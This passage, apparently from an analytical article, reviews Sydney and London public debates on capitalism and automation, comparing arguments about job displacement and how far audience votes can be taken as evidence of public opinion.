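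The Centre has since applied the same principles to AI in a new edition of *Ethical by Design* (2026) by Aubrey Blanche, which covers biased decisions, opaque algorithms, environmental damage and the misuse of generative AI. The first edition already described AI helping to decide prison sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the Centre's claim that in 2018 AI was "still largely confined to research labs and industry conversations".

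### Automation and capitalism

The last of the three debates, on 23 October 2018, was about capitalism. The Ethics Centre's *Capitalism is Destroying Us* (2018) nevertheless led with the question of how people would survive in a capitalist society when automation was making their jobs obsolete.

Judging by their stated views, two speakers criticised capitalism and two defended it. Alan Schwartz, an investor and the president of Philanthropy Australia, thought its focus on profit overlooked other things people value, such as the environment. He was also a donor to The Ethics Centre, according to its annual review. Kween G, a hip hop artist and radio producer, called capitalism "profit over people". James Bartholomew, a London author and columnist, called it the best system for human flourishing and pointed to the horrors of communism. Eugenie Joseph, an economist at the Centre for Independent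 Studies, credited it with reducing poverty worldwide.

It is not known whether anyone argued about automation on the night. None of the speakers' summaries mentions it, and after the opening question the Centre's description covers the environment, inequality and China.

Automation could have supported either side. When a machine takes over a person's job, the work still gets done, often more cheaply, so society as a whole is no poorer. But the worker loses their income, and the savings go first to whoever owns the machine. The affirmative could have argued that capitalism turns a gain into a loss for displaced workers. The negative could have answered that the gain is what matters, and that taxes and welfare can share it without replacing capitalism.

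The choice between these positions depends partly on whether, as the Centre's description claims, "every dollar earned is someone else's loss". If so, owners could profit from automation only by making others poorer. But the description also says that capitalism made China prosper, which is hard to explain if every gain is someone else's loss. Longstaff was more hopeful in the annual review. He expected new technologies to disrupt the employment of hundreds of thousands of people, but thought they could also create a world of plenty without drudgery, and that people could choose which future they got.

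Intelligence Squared's London series, rather than IQ2 Australia, held a debate specifically about automation in 2015. The motion was "Be Afraid, Be Very Afraid: The Robots are Coming and They Will Steal Our ...". The economist George Magnus and the internet entrepreneur Andrew Keen spoke for it. The biographer Walter Isaacson and Pippa Malmgren, who had co-founded a drone company, spoke against it.

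The organisers wrote that computers or robots could take over one in three jobs within 20 years. They listed drivers, postmen and care workers among those most at risk, and noted that software was already replacing junior lawyers by searching documents for evidence. They said teachers, priests and social workers were likely to be safe because their work needs human skills, though that reasoning would seem to protect care workers too. Pessimists also worried that the gains would go to people already rich enough to own the technology.

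The optimists pointed out that machines had wiped out farm jobs in the nineteenth century, but millions of people had found work in the new factories. They argued that AI would likewise cut costs, and that the resulting boom would create jobs nobody could yet imagine. They also expected AI to make scientists and doctors better at their work without replacing them.

Both sides could accept the figure of one in three. If the losses were spread evenly over 20 years, about 1.7 per cent of the original jobs would go each year, which needn't cause mass unemployment if new jobs appeared at the same rate. But the motion was about livelihoods, and a new job helps displaced workers only if they can get it. A 50-year-old driver gains little from a vacancy for a software engineer in another city. The farming example shows that total employment can recover, but not how long people went without work or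 whether the same people found it again.

The Sydney motion closest to the capitalism debate with a known vote is "Only capitalism can save the planet", from August 2010. Green Left (2010), a left-wing newspaper, reported 47.5 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against, with the rest undecided. It wrote that Lucy Turnbull, a former mayor of Sydney who defended capitalism, had "only managed to convince" 47.5 per cent, but some of those people had presumably agreed with her when they arrived. Audience members had also paid $32 each. By August 2019, The Ethics Centre's *Democracy Is Failing the People* (2019) listed general tickets at $49 and student tickets at $16, plus a booking fee. Even a full set of votes from 2017 and 2018 would have been a poor measure of how many Australians feared for their jobs, because people who were short of money or working that evening were less likely to attend.
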